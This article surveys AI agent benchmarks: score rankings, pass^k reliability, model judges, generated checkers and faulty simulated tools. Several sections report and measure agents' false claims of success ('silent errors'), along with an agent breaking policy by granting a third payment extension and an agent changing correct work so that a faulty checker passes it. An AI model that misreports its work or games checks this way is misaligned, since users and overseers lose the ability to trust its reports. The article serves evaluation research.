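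The rankings agree better than the scores. Five models have results on the other three benchmarks:

| Model | WildClawBench | RealClawBench | STAGE-Claw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2 | 65.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.7 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 57.4 | 65.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 | 53.7 | 47.5 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro change places in the rankings. This is some evidence that the benchmarks measure a common ability despite their different tasks and graders. Small score differences are less reliable. On RealClawBench, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 0.8 points, but GPT-5.5 led by almost 10 on 34 more tasks that Lv and colleagues built from later sessions.

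Averaged over five harnesses and three effort settings, GPT-6 Astra led ShellBench with 62.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than these averages at its highest setting, with 66.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote the scenarios, helped to test the tasks' difficulty and served as the judge. Koc, Washikar and colleagues don't report whether these roles affected its score.

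For the best models, the harness mattered about as much as the model. Among the top five, the typical gap was 7.9 points between the best and worst model in the same harness, and 9.6 points between the best and worst harness for the same model. Across all 18 models that ran in every harness, the typical gap was 47.9 points between models and 8.3 points between harnesses.

ShellBench also shows how consistent the agents are, since each one tried every task three times under the same settings. GPT-6 Astra passed at least once in 75.1% of these groups and all three times in 48.8%. If every attempt at every task had had the same 62.5% chance, the figures would have been about 95% and 24%:

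1 − 0.375³ ≈ 0.95 and 0.625³ ≈ 0.24.

The real figures are much closer together, so GPT-6 Astra must have reliably passed some tasks and failed others. Still, in about a quarter of the groups it both passed and failed at least once. Koc points out that some of this variation may come from the judge, which graded each run only once.

Agents that got the work right did not always do it safely. Of the 40,871 ShellBench attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4,560, or 11.2%, failed a safety criterion. The safety criteria include actions an agent should have avoided and warning signs it should have mentioned. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion about picking up a child from school, which an agent could fail by leaving the pickup out of its plan. The figure therefore reflects unmet requirements, and Koc, Washikar and colleagues say that it does not measure how much harm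 would have followed.

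## How often agents report success that the records contradict

An agent makes a silent error when it fails at a task but reports success. The user then has no reason to check the work, whereas an admitted failure would let them finish the job or ask someone else. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, an agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. It set the field to the text "False" instead of the logical value False. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The tool returned no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the new field value and the time of the update as evidence.

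The rate of silent errors depends heavily on the denominator. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports 616 silent errors in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. That is 6.2% of all runs, 35.6% of failed runs, and about 7% of the agents' claims of success, assuming every successful run ended with such a claim.

### Agents' claims on τ²-bench and AppWorld

Advani used published runs from eight models and sorted the final messages of the 1,730 failed runs by their wording. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" counted as a claim of success. Phrases such as "I cannot", or a transfer to a human, counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as unclear. Human labels for 200 of the messages agreed with this method 91.5% of the time.

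| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Claimed success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

If all the unclear messages were false claims, the overall share would rise from 35.6% to 56.5% of failures.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can see whether a fix worked. This might explain why silent errors were so rare there, since an agent can't easily tell customers that a broken phone works. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because τ²-bench has just one such domain, which may differ from the others in other ways.

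The rate varied as much between models as between domains. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failed runs, two Claude models in 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Advani didn't need to interpret wording because agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. The models were old, with GPT-4o among the newest. The figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. It also leaves out runs that stopped without writing a status, so it is not the share of all failures that agents reported as successes.

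Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of the failures studied on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70.1% of those on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. The agents that claimed success seem to have stopped early, without the repeated errors that might have warned them.

### How ThinkingBox runs fail

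ThinkingBox tests agents on 507 workflows in five fictional businesses: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. The agent must follow a written policy and talk to a simulated user, who reveals some facts only when asked. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains that each attempt starts with new tool processes and the same initial records, so attempts can run in parallel without affecting one another.

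A run passes only if the final database fully matches the expected one. For 30 of the tasks, a model judge also checks the final reply. For the other 477, the grader ignores the reply, so an agent that issues a refund but tells the customer the refund was denied would still pass.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al.), which introduced the benchmark, sorts failed runs into four categories. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In 10.3%, the agent made a wrong change. In 7.0%, it gave an incomplete or contradictory reply, and in 2.9% it never attempted a necessary change. A run with several faults goes into the first category that fits, and tool errors come first, so wrong changes probably occurred in more than 10.3% of failures.

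In one silent error at the bank, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for write access. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error with the message that the employee already had access to the panel. The agent should have revoked the old access first. Instead, it told the employee that it had updated the access.

Comparing the agent's words with the database would have caught that error, but it would have missed an error at the insurer. A customer there asked for more time to pay after already using both of the extensions that the policy allowed in 12 months. The agent broke the policy by granting a third, then accurately reported that the account now showed three.

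Li, Ko and colleagues also tested how many of 79,853 failed runs from 12 models would look like successes to a simpler grader. In 84.9% of the runs, the agent ended with a completion marker and no open question. In 80.9%, it had also called a tool that changes records. In 67.2%, the run met all these conditions and the last tool reply contained no explicit error.

These percentages can include runs without a silent error. Agents had instructions to use the marker for any final answer or polite goodbye, so an honest refusal could count as a clean ending. In one retail run, a customer asked for the status of a support ticket, and the agent correctly said it was open. The run failed because the agent did not put the ticket on hold while the carrier looked for the package, as the policy required. The agent had not claimed to have put it on hold.

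### Success in one run and in twenty

If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k runs succeed is

pᵏ.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has only about a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). This calculation is valid for a single task or a set of tasks with the same success rate, but not when the 90% is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty.

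Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent succeeds on one every time and on the other 80% of the time. The average is again 90%. But the agent will pass the first task in all 20 runs, and has a 1.2% chance of doing so on the second. The expected share of tasks passed 20 times is

(1 + 0.8²⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.51,

more than four times the 12% calculated from the average. In general, one has to raise each task's own probability to the power k and then take the average:

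(p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Mᵏ) / M,

where M is the number of tasks. This is never lower than the figure calculated from the average probability, and the difference grows as the tasks become more unequal.

The three attempts per task in ShellBench already pointed to this effect, and in ThinkingBox it is enormous. Li, Ko and colleagues ran every model 20 times on every task:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
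|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 18 | 411 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.7% | 0 | 129 | 378 |

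Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs and never passed 106 others. If it had the same 66.5% chance of passing every task, we would expect it to pass fewer than one task in all 20 runs (0.665²⁰ ≈ 0.0003 per task), and it would almost certainly pass every task at least once.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. Kimi K3 solved 476 tasks at least once, against 360 for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3 would be the better choice if someone could check several attempts and keep a good one. GPT-6 Astra would suit a business that could find out which tasks it handles reliably and assign it only those.

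Even 20 successes in a row are limited evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails one run in ten has a 12% chance of producing them. The simulated user also adds some variation, because it phrases its replies differently each time and occasionally says something its instructions don't support. In an audit of 19,390 of its replies, two model judges flagged 6.3% as unsupported, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they checked.

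The counts in the table are safer to compare than the published "pass^20" percentages, which don't all use the same formula. Microsoft first gave GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 25.25%, which is 128 of 507 tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues give it 30.62% with the same 128 tasks, because the newer formula raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task passed in 19 of 20 runs adds 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 of a task. The 47.53% reported for Claude Opus 5 is 241 of 507 tasks, with no partial credit.

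### Silent errors in graphical interfaces

Agents that work by clicking and typing often judge their success by what is on the screen. *Coati* (2026), a paper on a phone agent, describes a run in which the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold". It hid one of six and claimed to have finished. The other five were further down the page, so the claim passed a check of the final screen.

*Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) measured such errors and tested CommitJIT, a software wrapper designed to prevent them. The wrapper checks only actions that change something, such as submitting a form, because checking every step would cause too many false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 5% of correct steps, checking all 25 steps of a run gives a 72% chance of at least one false stop (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 14% for checking only three.

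After a change, the wrapper checks the saved values. If any are wrong, it sends the agent the differences and allows up to two repairs before handing the task to a person. Each accepted run gets a digitally signed receipt that shows how the wrapper checked it. The weakest check uses the same screen after saving. Stronger ones reopen the record, read it in a separate session or query the database. If a run used several checks, the receipt lists the weakest.

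Abrich defines the silent error rate as

silent error rate = runs accepted as complete that failed or broke a policy / all runs.

Without the wrapper, a run counts as accepted when the agent declares that it has finished.

The two baseline rates come from HealthAdminBench, where agents work with patient records, insurers' websites and faxes. In the first test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted 26 tasks and together succeeded in 20 of the 52 runs. Abrich counted all 32 failures as silent errors, so the silent error rate was the same as the failure rate, 61.5%.

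The second test gave GPT-6.1 Terra all 135 tasks without the clinics' policies. Its silent error rate was lower, at 32.6%, but only because it made no claim in 82 of the runs. Its claims were less trustworthy: it declared completion in the other 53 runs, and 44 of those declarations (83%) were wrong.

In the 52-run test, the wrapper reduced silent errors from 32 to 1, but it accepted only 7 runs as complete, 6 of them correct. Without it, all 52 were accepted and 20 were correct. The wrapper handed the other 45 runs to a person, including 17 in which the agent had done the job correctly. On all 135 tasks, silent errors fell from 44 to 24 and accepted correct runs from 9 to 5. Silent errors fell in this larger test only because the wrapper accepted fewer runs. Of the 29 it accepted, 24 were wrong (83%), the same share as without it.

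The wrapper worked better in some other settings:

| Benchmark | Runs | Silent errors, without → with wrapper | Correct runs accepted, without → with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERPBench (business software) | 16 | 5 → 0 | 11 → 13 |
| OS-Harm (desktop safety) | 20 | 7 → 1 | 12 → 12 |
| MedHarnessBench (clinical work) | 12 | 11 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| WorkArena (IT service forms) | 12 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 8 |
| Windows desktop tasks | 11 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 8 |

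On ERPBench, all 13 runs with a "verified" receipt were correct, and the three without one were all failures. On MedHarnessBench, the wrapper avoided silent errors only by accepting no runs. An earlier version had signed "verified" receipts for all 12 runs, all of which were wrong. It could check that the agent had saved a note or an order, but not whether the clinical decision was right.

The agents on WorkArena and the Windows tasks made no silent errors even without the wrapper. They failed some tasks but didn't report success on any of those. The samples were small, and zero errors in 12 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 22%. The WorkArena tasks were also narrow, with three versions each of four form-filling tasks. A larger test of 60 tasks in four web apps, run after software upgrades, also found few silent errors. Gemini 4 and Claude 5.5 made two each.

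Abrich, who runs the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it, has already retracted one result. The first version of the paper reported that after a crash, agents without the wrapper often saved the same record twice. Those agents could see only buttons, links and form fields, so they often couldn't tell that the record was already there. When every agent could read the page text, none of them created a duplicate in 32 runs.

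Two other studies tested ways to reduce false claims. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents worked in computer-aided design software. When they answered in one go, 64.1% of their claims of success were correct. When they had to measure the result first, this rose to 96.0%, and the share of all attempts that succeeded rose from 64.1% to 77.6%. The rate of silent failures fell from 14.1% to 3.2%. In *Coati*, an audit rejected 61 completion claims, and the agent went on to solve 40 of those tasks. False claims fell from 8.0% to 5.4% of accepted completions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

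### What happens to a score that relies on the agent's claim

Advani's counts show how much a benchmark could overstate success if it relied on the agents' own claims. In the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the agents succeeded in 77.9% of runs. Counting false claims of success as successes would raise the score to 88.2%, assuming that the agents also claimed success whenever they succeeded. In telecom, the score would rise only from 89.1% to 89.5%. The agents would then appear almost equally good in all three domains, although they failed about twice as often in airline and retail as in telecom.

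Such a grader could also rank models wrongly. Suppose two models each fail 20% of tasks, but one claims success in 13% of its failures and the other in 79%, the lowest and highest shares that Advani found on τ²-bench. The first would score 82.6% and the second 95.8%, so the model with the less reliable reports would rank higher.

False reports of success affect graders that accept a statement such as "I have cancelled the booking" as proof of the cancellation. They don't affect benchmarks that compare an agent's answer with a reference answer, because a wrong answer won't match the reference even if the agent says it is correct.

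These rates do not apply to agents in general. An agent can make a silent error only when it fails a task, so harder tasks create more opportunities for silent errors. Most of the tasks simulate customer service and office administration, and the AppWorld runs used models that are now several generations old. Li, Ko and colleagues do not claim that ThinkingBox represents all business work, and the benchmark excludes workflows with several defensible outcomes. People might disagree about whether an agent had completed such a workflow, and a stored record could not show whether the agent's claim of success was false.

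## Model judges and generated checkers

A database record can show whether an agent cancelled a booking, but not whether a market report is convincing or a slide is easy to read. Some other results could be checked by a script, but nobody has written one, and others have a right answer that changes whenever a website is updated. In these cases, developers usually have a language model judge the run, as in PinchBench's writing tasks, or have a model write the checking program.

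*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a phone user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. A transcript judge, which reads the agent's messages and tool calls or looks at screenshots, can easily miss the extra clips, and one that saw only the last screenshot passed the run. A tool-using judge can open the phone's media library and count the clips, and one that queried the library rejected the run. A generated checker is a program written by a model, and it can compare the library before and after the run if it has both states. The generated script in this case had no snapshot from before the run, and it passed the run.

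### Giving the judge tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tools help, using 516 agent runs on 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office programs. People labelled most of the search answers, and a vote of six models settled the rest. For the other tasks, scripts supplied the first labels and people checked them.

For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the resulting state. For search tasks, the judge could open web pages. One search task asked for films released on the same day in China and the United States. The judge confirmed the release date of *The Beekeeper* on Box Office Mojo and Wikipedia.

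The baseline was the same model without tools. The score was F1, which combines the share of passed runs that had succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge passed. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Using a stronger model helped about as much as adding tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them.

The error rates for DeepSeek V3.2 show where the gain came from:

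| Tasks | Failed runs it passed, without → with tools | Successes it failed, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth search | 20.6% → 36.1% | 49.3% → 17.4% |
| Files | 49.8% → 49.3% | 30.5% → 8.6% |
| Databases | 69.8% → 56.6% | 11.4% → 6.4% |
| Presentations | 11.1% → 11.1% | 54.0% → 20.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 33.3% → 19.3% | 28.1% → 21.1% |

With tools, the model mainly got better at passing successful runs. It still passed half of the failed file runs, and on in-depth search it passed more failed runs than it had without tools. This weakness is partly hidden in the F1 scores. The error rates imply that about 45% of the file runs were successes, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 62. DeepSeek V3.2 had an F1 of 60.3 on the file tasks without tools and 72.6 with them.

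In the file tasks, Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of the judge's wrong verdicts to misread tool output and 37% to bad reasoning from correct evidence. Missing tool calls were rarely the cause. In one example, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge detected this but passed the run, describing the agent's interpretation as defensible. The official script requires every copy to move. Many people would want to keep one copy in place, so the error is partly due to how the instruction was worded.

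### Probing the machine after the run

VeriCUA is a tool-using judge for agents that operate computers and phones. After the agent has stopped, a model looks at which apps, folders and databases exist, then turns the instruction into a list of requirements. For each requirement, it chooses checks, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot.

VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn the findings into a verdict. A requirement counts as met only if an observation of the machine supports it, so the agent's own claim is never enough. It counts as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. If a necessary requirement is still undecided and none is unmet, VeriCUA gives no verdict.

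Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two baselines. One was a judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot and answered in one word. The other was a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once with full access to the device. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, and each benchmark's official grader supplied the reference verdicts. The published precision and recall correspond to these counts:

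| Benchmark | Method | Failed runs passed | Successful runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 6 of 41 | 10 of 33 |
| | Generated script | 8 of 41 | 5 of 33 |
| | VeriCUA | 3 of 41 | 4 of 33 |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 56 of 201 | 40 of 160 |
| | Generated script | 52 of 201 | 35 of 160 |
| | VeriCUA | 28 of 201 | 46 of 160 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Final screenshot | 32 of 129 | 16 of 40 |
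| | Generated script | 28 of 129 | 11 of 40 |
| | VeriCUA | 7 of 129 | 16 of 40 |

VeriCUA had the fewest false passes on every benchmark. On OSWorld it also had the most false fails, partly because a missing verdict counts as a fail. It gave no verdict on 22% of the OSWorld runs and 30% of the ScienceBoard runs.

These errors would change the agents' scores. The official success rate on ScienceBoard was 23.7%, but it would have been 33.1% with the screenshot judge, 33.7% with the generated scripts and 18.3% with VeriCUA. Even VeriCUA, which made the fewest mistakes, would have lowered the rate by more than five points. Some disagreements are the official grader's own mistakes. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes on OSWorld were successes that the official grader had wrongly failed.

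VeriCUA's advantage shrinks when it has only a recording of the run. On 1,019 recordings with human labels, it was right 87.2% of the time, while a single call to the same model was right 87.0% of the time. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time and the single call 57.0%. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per recording, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. With access to the machine, it used only about 39,000, compared with 16,000 for a generated script.

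### Checkers for repeated use

Once a model has written a checker, running it requires no further model calls. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such checkers can be trusted over many runs. Its 97 tasks use copies of four web services: Linear (a project tracker), Slack, Box (a file store) and a calendar. For each task, a model writes a function, `verify(task, before, after)`, which compares the states before and after the run and returns pass, fail or unknown.

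The researchers tested the programs on ordinary end states of agent runs, on alternative results that the instruction permits, and on failures made by altering a correct result to break a known requirement. The baseline was a tool-using judge that examined both states from scratch each time, with up to 12 model calls. In the main comparison, DeepSeek Flash both wrote the programs and served as the judge.

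One set of tests used 99 failed states and 36 correct ones from tasks that depend on a collection of items. The programs accepted 3.5% of the failed states, while the judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of the correct states, compared with 98.6% for the judge. If half of an agent's runs succeeded and these rates held, its measured success rate would be 41% with the programs and 65% with the judge.

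The judge did better than the programs on 556 ordinary endings, with a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and on failures) of 99.0% against 92.1%. The judge's high rate of false passes may therefore be specific to carefully constructed failures, which can look almost the same as a correct result.

Ning and colleagues examined 149 of the programs' false fails and traced 109 to the way the program handled identifiers or data formats. Another eight occurred because the program left out legitimate alternatives, and nine because it required the agent to preserve something the user hadn't asked to keep.

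A reusable checker also has to work when the starting data changes. One task tells the agent to assign a garden plot to Rashida and "keep its initial status". One model-written checker stored the word "Active", the plot's status when the checker was written, instead of reading the current status. When the plot started as Dormant, the checker rejected agents that kept that status and accepted agents that wrongly changed it to Active. Such errors were uncommon. Of 96 checkers written by DeepSeek Flash, 89 passed every main test on the original data and 83 did so after a relevant change to the data.

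A wrong rejection can do damage if the agent acts on it. In one Linear task, an agent correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the checker required the old team. The agent was told only that the check had not accepted its work. It then moved two issues to the old team, and the checker passed the result.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same strictness in a broader test. Nineteen models wrote checkers for 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. In the records the paper analysed, about nine in ten wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. One checker that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a bank task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless query. Running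 each checker on one known correct solution would expose most of these errors.

### How a judge's errors change a score

Suppose θ is an agent's true success rate, f is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and m is the share of successful runs that it fails. The judged success rate is

p = (1 − m)θ + f(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 30% of failures (f) and rejects 10% of successes (m). An agent that succeeds 60% of the time then scores 66%, and one that succeeds 55% of the time scores 63%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, but the order stays the same. As long as f and m are the same for both agents and add up to less than 100%, the judge can't reverse their order except by chance.

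The agents' ranking can change if the judge passes one agent's failures more often than the other's. In this invented example, each agent attempts 200 tasks, and the judge passes 20% of agent A's failures but 40% of agent B's, perhaps because B writes more convincing reports.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that the judge passes | 108 | 99 |
| Successes that the judge fails | 12 | 11 |
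| Failures that the judge passes | 16 | 36 |
| Failures that the judge fails | 64 | 54 |
| True success rate | 120 / 200 = 60% | 110 / 200 = 55% |
| Judged success rate | 124 / 200 = 62% | 135 / 200 = 67.5% |

The judge adds 2 points to A's score and 12.5 to B's. This 10.5-point difference is larger than A's true lead of 5 points, so B scores higher.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

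θ = (p − f) / (1 − m − f).

With B's own error rates, this gives (0.675 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 55%, which is correct. With the rates measured on A, it gives (0.675 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 68%, slightly worse than no correction. The correction therefore requires labelled runs from the agent under test. Using another agent's rates causes larger errors when the judge is poor, because the divisor is then small and magnifies any mismatch.

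*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found large differences of this kind. Three judges read code repairs by 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench issues, without running the tests. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed repairs, depending on the agent. On the same issues, all three judges passed a larger share of failed repairs from stronger agents than from weaker ones. Correcting a new agent version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

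The judges' overall rankings of the 35 agents were still fairly close to the test-based ranking. The main danger was overconfidence about small differences. In 8 of 60 comparisons between two versions, a judge found a clear improvement where the test results were inconclusive.

In another of Li's experiments, a judge ranked two agents in the opposite order from the benchmark's database check. In the retail tasks of τ-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the database in the right state in 71.1% of runs and GPT-4o in 62.0%. GPT-6 Sol, judging from the transcripts, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. Part of the reason was that the written policy forbids calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule constantly and GPT-4o much less often, but the database check ignores it. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts are therefore a defensible test of whether the agent followed the policy,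 but a misleading measure of whether it carried out the customer's request.

Judges' error rates also vary with the length of the run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that works slowly but correctly could therefore lose many points.

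### Are models the only affordable graders?

The main argument for model judges is cost. Expert reviewers are too expensive to read every run of every new model, and a script can't assess an essay. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes model judges as a cheap way to run large benchmarks and monitor systems continuously, but acknowledges that they make systematic errors.

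Judges can also be quite accurate when they are given notes on what each task requires. With such notes, the judge in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) agreed with a human rater at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), people confirmed 89.3% of 150 assessments by a judge. People also disagree with each other. Li reports that two experts gave the same verdict on 89.3% of 84 web-agent runs.

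A judge can be 89% accurate and still be poor. If 90% of runs succeed, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites research in which judges rejected fewer than 25% of bad outputs, and notes that such an imbalance inflates accuracy.

Most of these error rates also come from tasks with a checkable result, where a model judge is least necessary. There is less evidence on open-ended work, though the human check of ShellBench's judge is one example. Errors are harder to define when judging whether a design is good, and human clients or project maintainers may apply standards that a scoring guide leaves out.

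Cost is a good reason to let a model grade most of the runs, but people can still check a random sample. In the invented example, a person might recheck 40 of agent B's 200 runs and find seven false passes and two false fails. The judge's score on that sample is five runs, or 12.5 percentage points, too high. Subtracting this from the judge's overall score of 67.5% gives the correct 55%. This method doesn't assume that the judge treats all agents alike, because the sample comes from the agent under test.

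Ameur and colleagues tested a more refined version of this method in simulations. When people labelled a random 12% of the runs, the average error was about 2 points. Correcting the judge's scores with separate error rates for different types of run left an average error of 19 points with 600 labelled runs and 8 points with 4,800.

A model judge and a small rechecked sample can reveal a large difference between two agents, but confirming a lead of a few points takes many reliable labels. With 40 rechecked runs, the margin of error around B's 55% would be about 15 points either way, far more than the true gap between the agents. The judge's verdicts on the remaining runs add little precision. When Li simulated comparisons of two versions with 80 labelled tasks, the test results alone gave a 95% interval 14.9 points wide, and adding a judge's verdicts narrowed it only to 14.2.

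## When the simulated tools or the graders are wrong

A model judge's mistakes vary from run to run, so rechecking a sample can correct for them. Repeating the runs doesn't correct for a fault in a simulated tool or a checking script, because the fault recurs every time. State checks can also be wrong, because they depend on the simulated tools working as described.

### Holding a tool to its description

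Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this assumption for 34 tools in four benchmarks: MedAgentBench (3 tools), τ²-bench (19), AgentDojo (7) and MM-ToolSandbox (5), which tests agents on tasks that mix text with other media. For each tool they wrote a contract, a list of conditions the tool should meet. They based most conditions on text the agent can see, such as the tool's description or replies, and quoted the passage that supports each one. A contract can state what must be true before a call, what the call must change, what it must leave unchanged and which arguments must have an effect.

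A program then checks the contract. It starts a fresh test environment, calls the tool, and compares the saved states from before and after the call. To test whether an argument has any effect, it calls the tool with several values for that argument and compares the resulting states. The researchers had no such program for MedAgentBench, so they read its code themselves.

Every simulation leaves something out. In their audit, Bellibatlu and colleagues count an omission as a defect unless text visible to the agent discloses it. A comment in the source code is not enough, because the agent never reads it. Developers can therefore repair a defect by changing either the code or the description the agent sees.

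The audit found seven tool defects:

| Benchmark | Tool | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Write to a patient record | Returns a success message but writes nothing |
| τ²-bench | Add data to a phone line | Accepts suspended lines, although the description requires an active one |
| τ²-bench | Cancel a flight reservation | Never makes the seats available again |
| AgentDojo | Update a scheduled payment | Can make a payment recurring but can't undo this |
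| AgentDojo | Reserve a rental car | Leaves the end time out of the stored reservation |
| AgentDojo | Invite a user to Slack | Ignores the email address for the invitation |
| MM-ToolSandbox | List Venmo activity | Ignores the requested sort order |

The eighth finding concerns MedAgentBench's grader.

Such a defect in the payment tool can mislead an agent. Suppose a user wants a monthly payment to stop repeating. The agent makes the correct tool call, and the tool reports that it has updated the payment, but the payment still repeats. If the agent passes this message on, it makes a silent error that the tool caused.

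The researchers later audited AgentDojo's remaining 18 tools that change state and found two more defects. One is in a tool for updating a user's details. The other is in a tool for cancelling calendar events. According to its description, a cancelled event will disappear from the calendar, but the code only changes the event's status, so the event still appears in searches and daily listings. At least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools therefore don't match their descriptions. There is no comparable rate for the other benchmarks, partly because the researchers included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench in the audit for defects they already knew about.

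The checking program contributed less to these findings than you would expect from its design. Bellibatlu and colleagues found seven of the eight original problems by reading code and the eighth with a simple scan of the source. The calendar cancellation was the only defect the program found in code nobody had suspected.

To measure how many faults the program misses, the researchers planted 51 in real tools. The program detected 11, missed 33 and gave no usable result on the other 7. In 29 of the 33 misses, a contract condition covered the fault, but no test call exposed it. Some of those faults may have had no effect.

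None of the program's 25 flags on planted faults was a false alarm, but it wrongly flagged two of five harmless cases built to look suspicious. In one case, it gave a hotel tool the same date with and without seconds. Because the results were identical, it reported that the tool ignored the date. A flag is therefore a reason to read the code, and a clean result is weak evidence that a tool works.

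### A patient record that never changes

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on clinical tasks in a simulated electronic health record. Of its 300 tasks, 150 only require the agent to find information. The other 150 can require it to add something to the record, such as an order, by sending a POST request, a standard web request for submitting data.

The software only checks that the request is in a readable format, then replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without writing any data. Jiang and colleagues describe this simplification in their paper, so they omitted the write deliberately. But the agent isn't told about it, and Bellibatlu and colleagues count the false message, not the missing write, as the defect.

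The grader then searches the transcript for the success message and checks the contents of the request that produced it. For 60 of the 150 action tasks, it uses no other evidence. For the other 90, it also reads existing patient data, but it doesn't read the new entry back from the record.

MedAgentBench's action score is a form of action matching rather than a state check, even though the benchmark has a working record system that agents can query. The published rates, from 0% to 71.3% across 12 models, measure how often each model composed the right request. This is useful because a model that gets the dose wrong in a request would also get it wrong in a hospital.

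The false message could also put careful agents at a disadvantage. An agent that reads the record back after placing an order will not find it. It might reasonably conclude that the request failed and try again, while an agent that trusts the message can finish. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and they don't attribute any published score to the defect.

### Refuelling a suspended phone line

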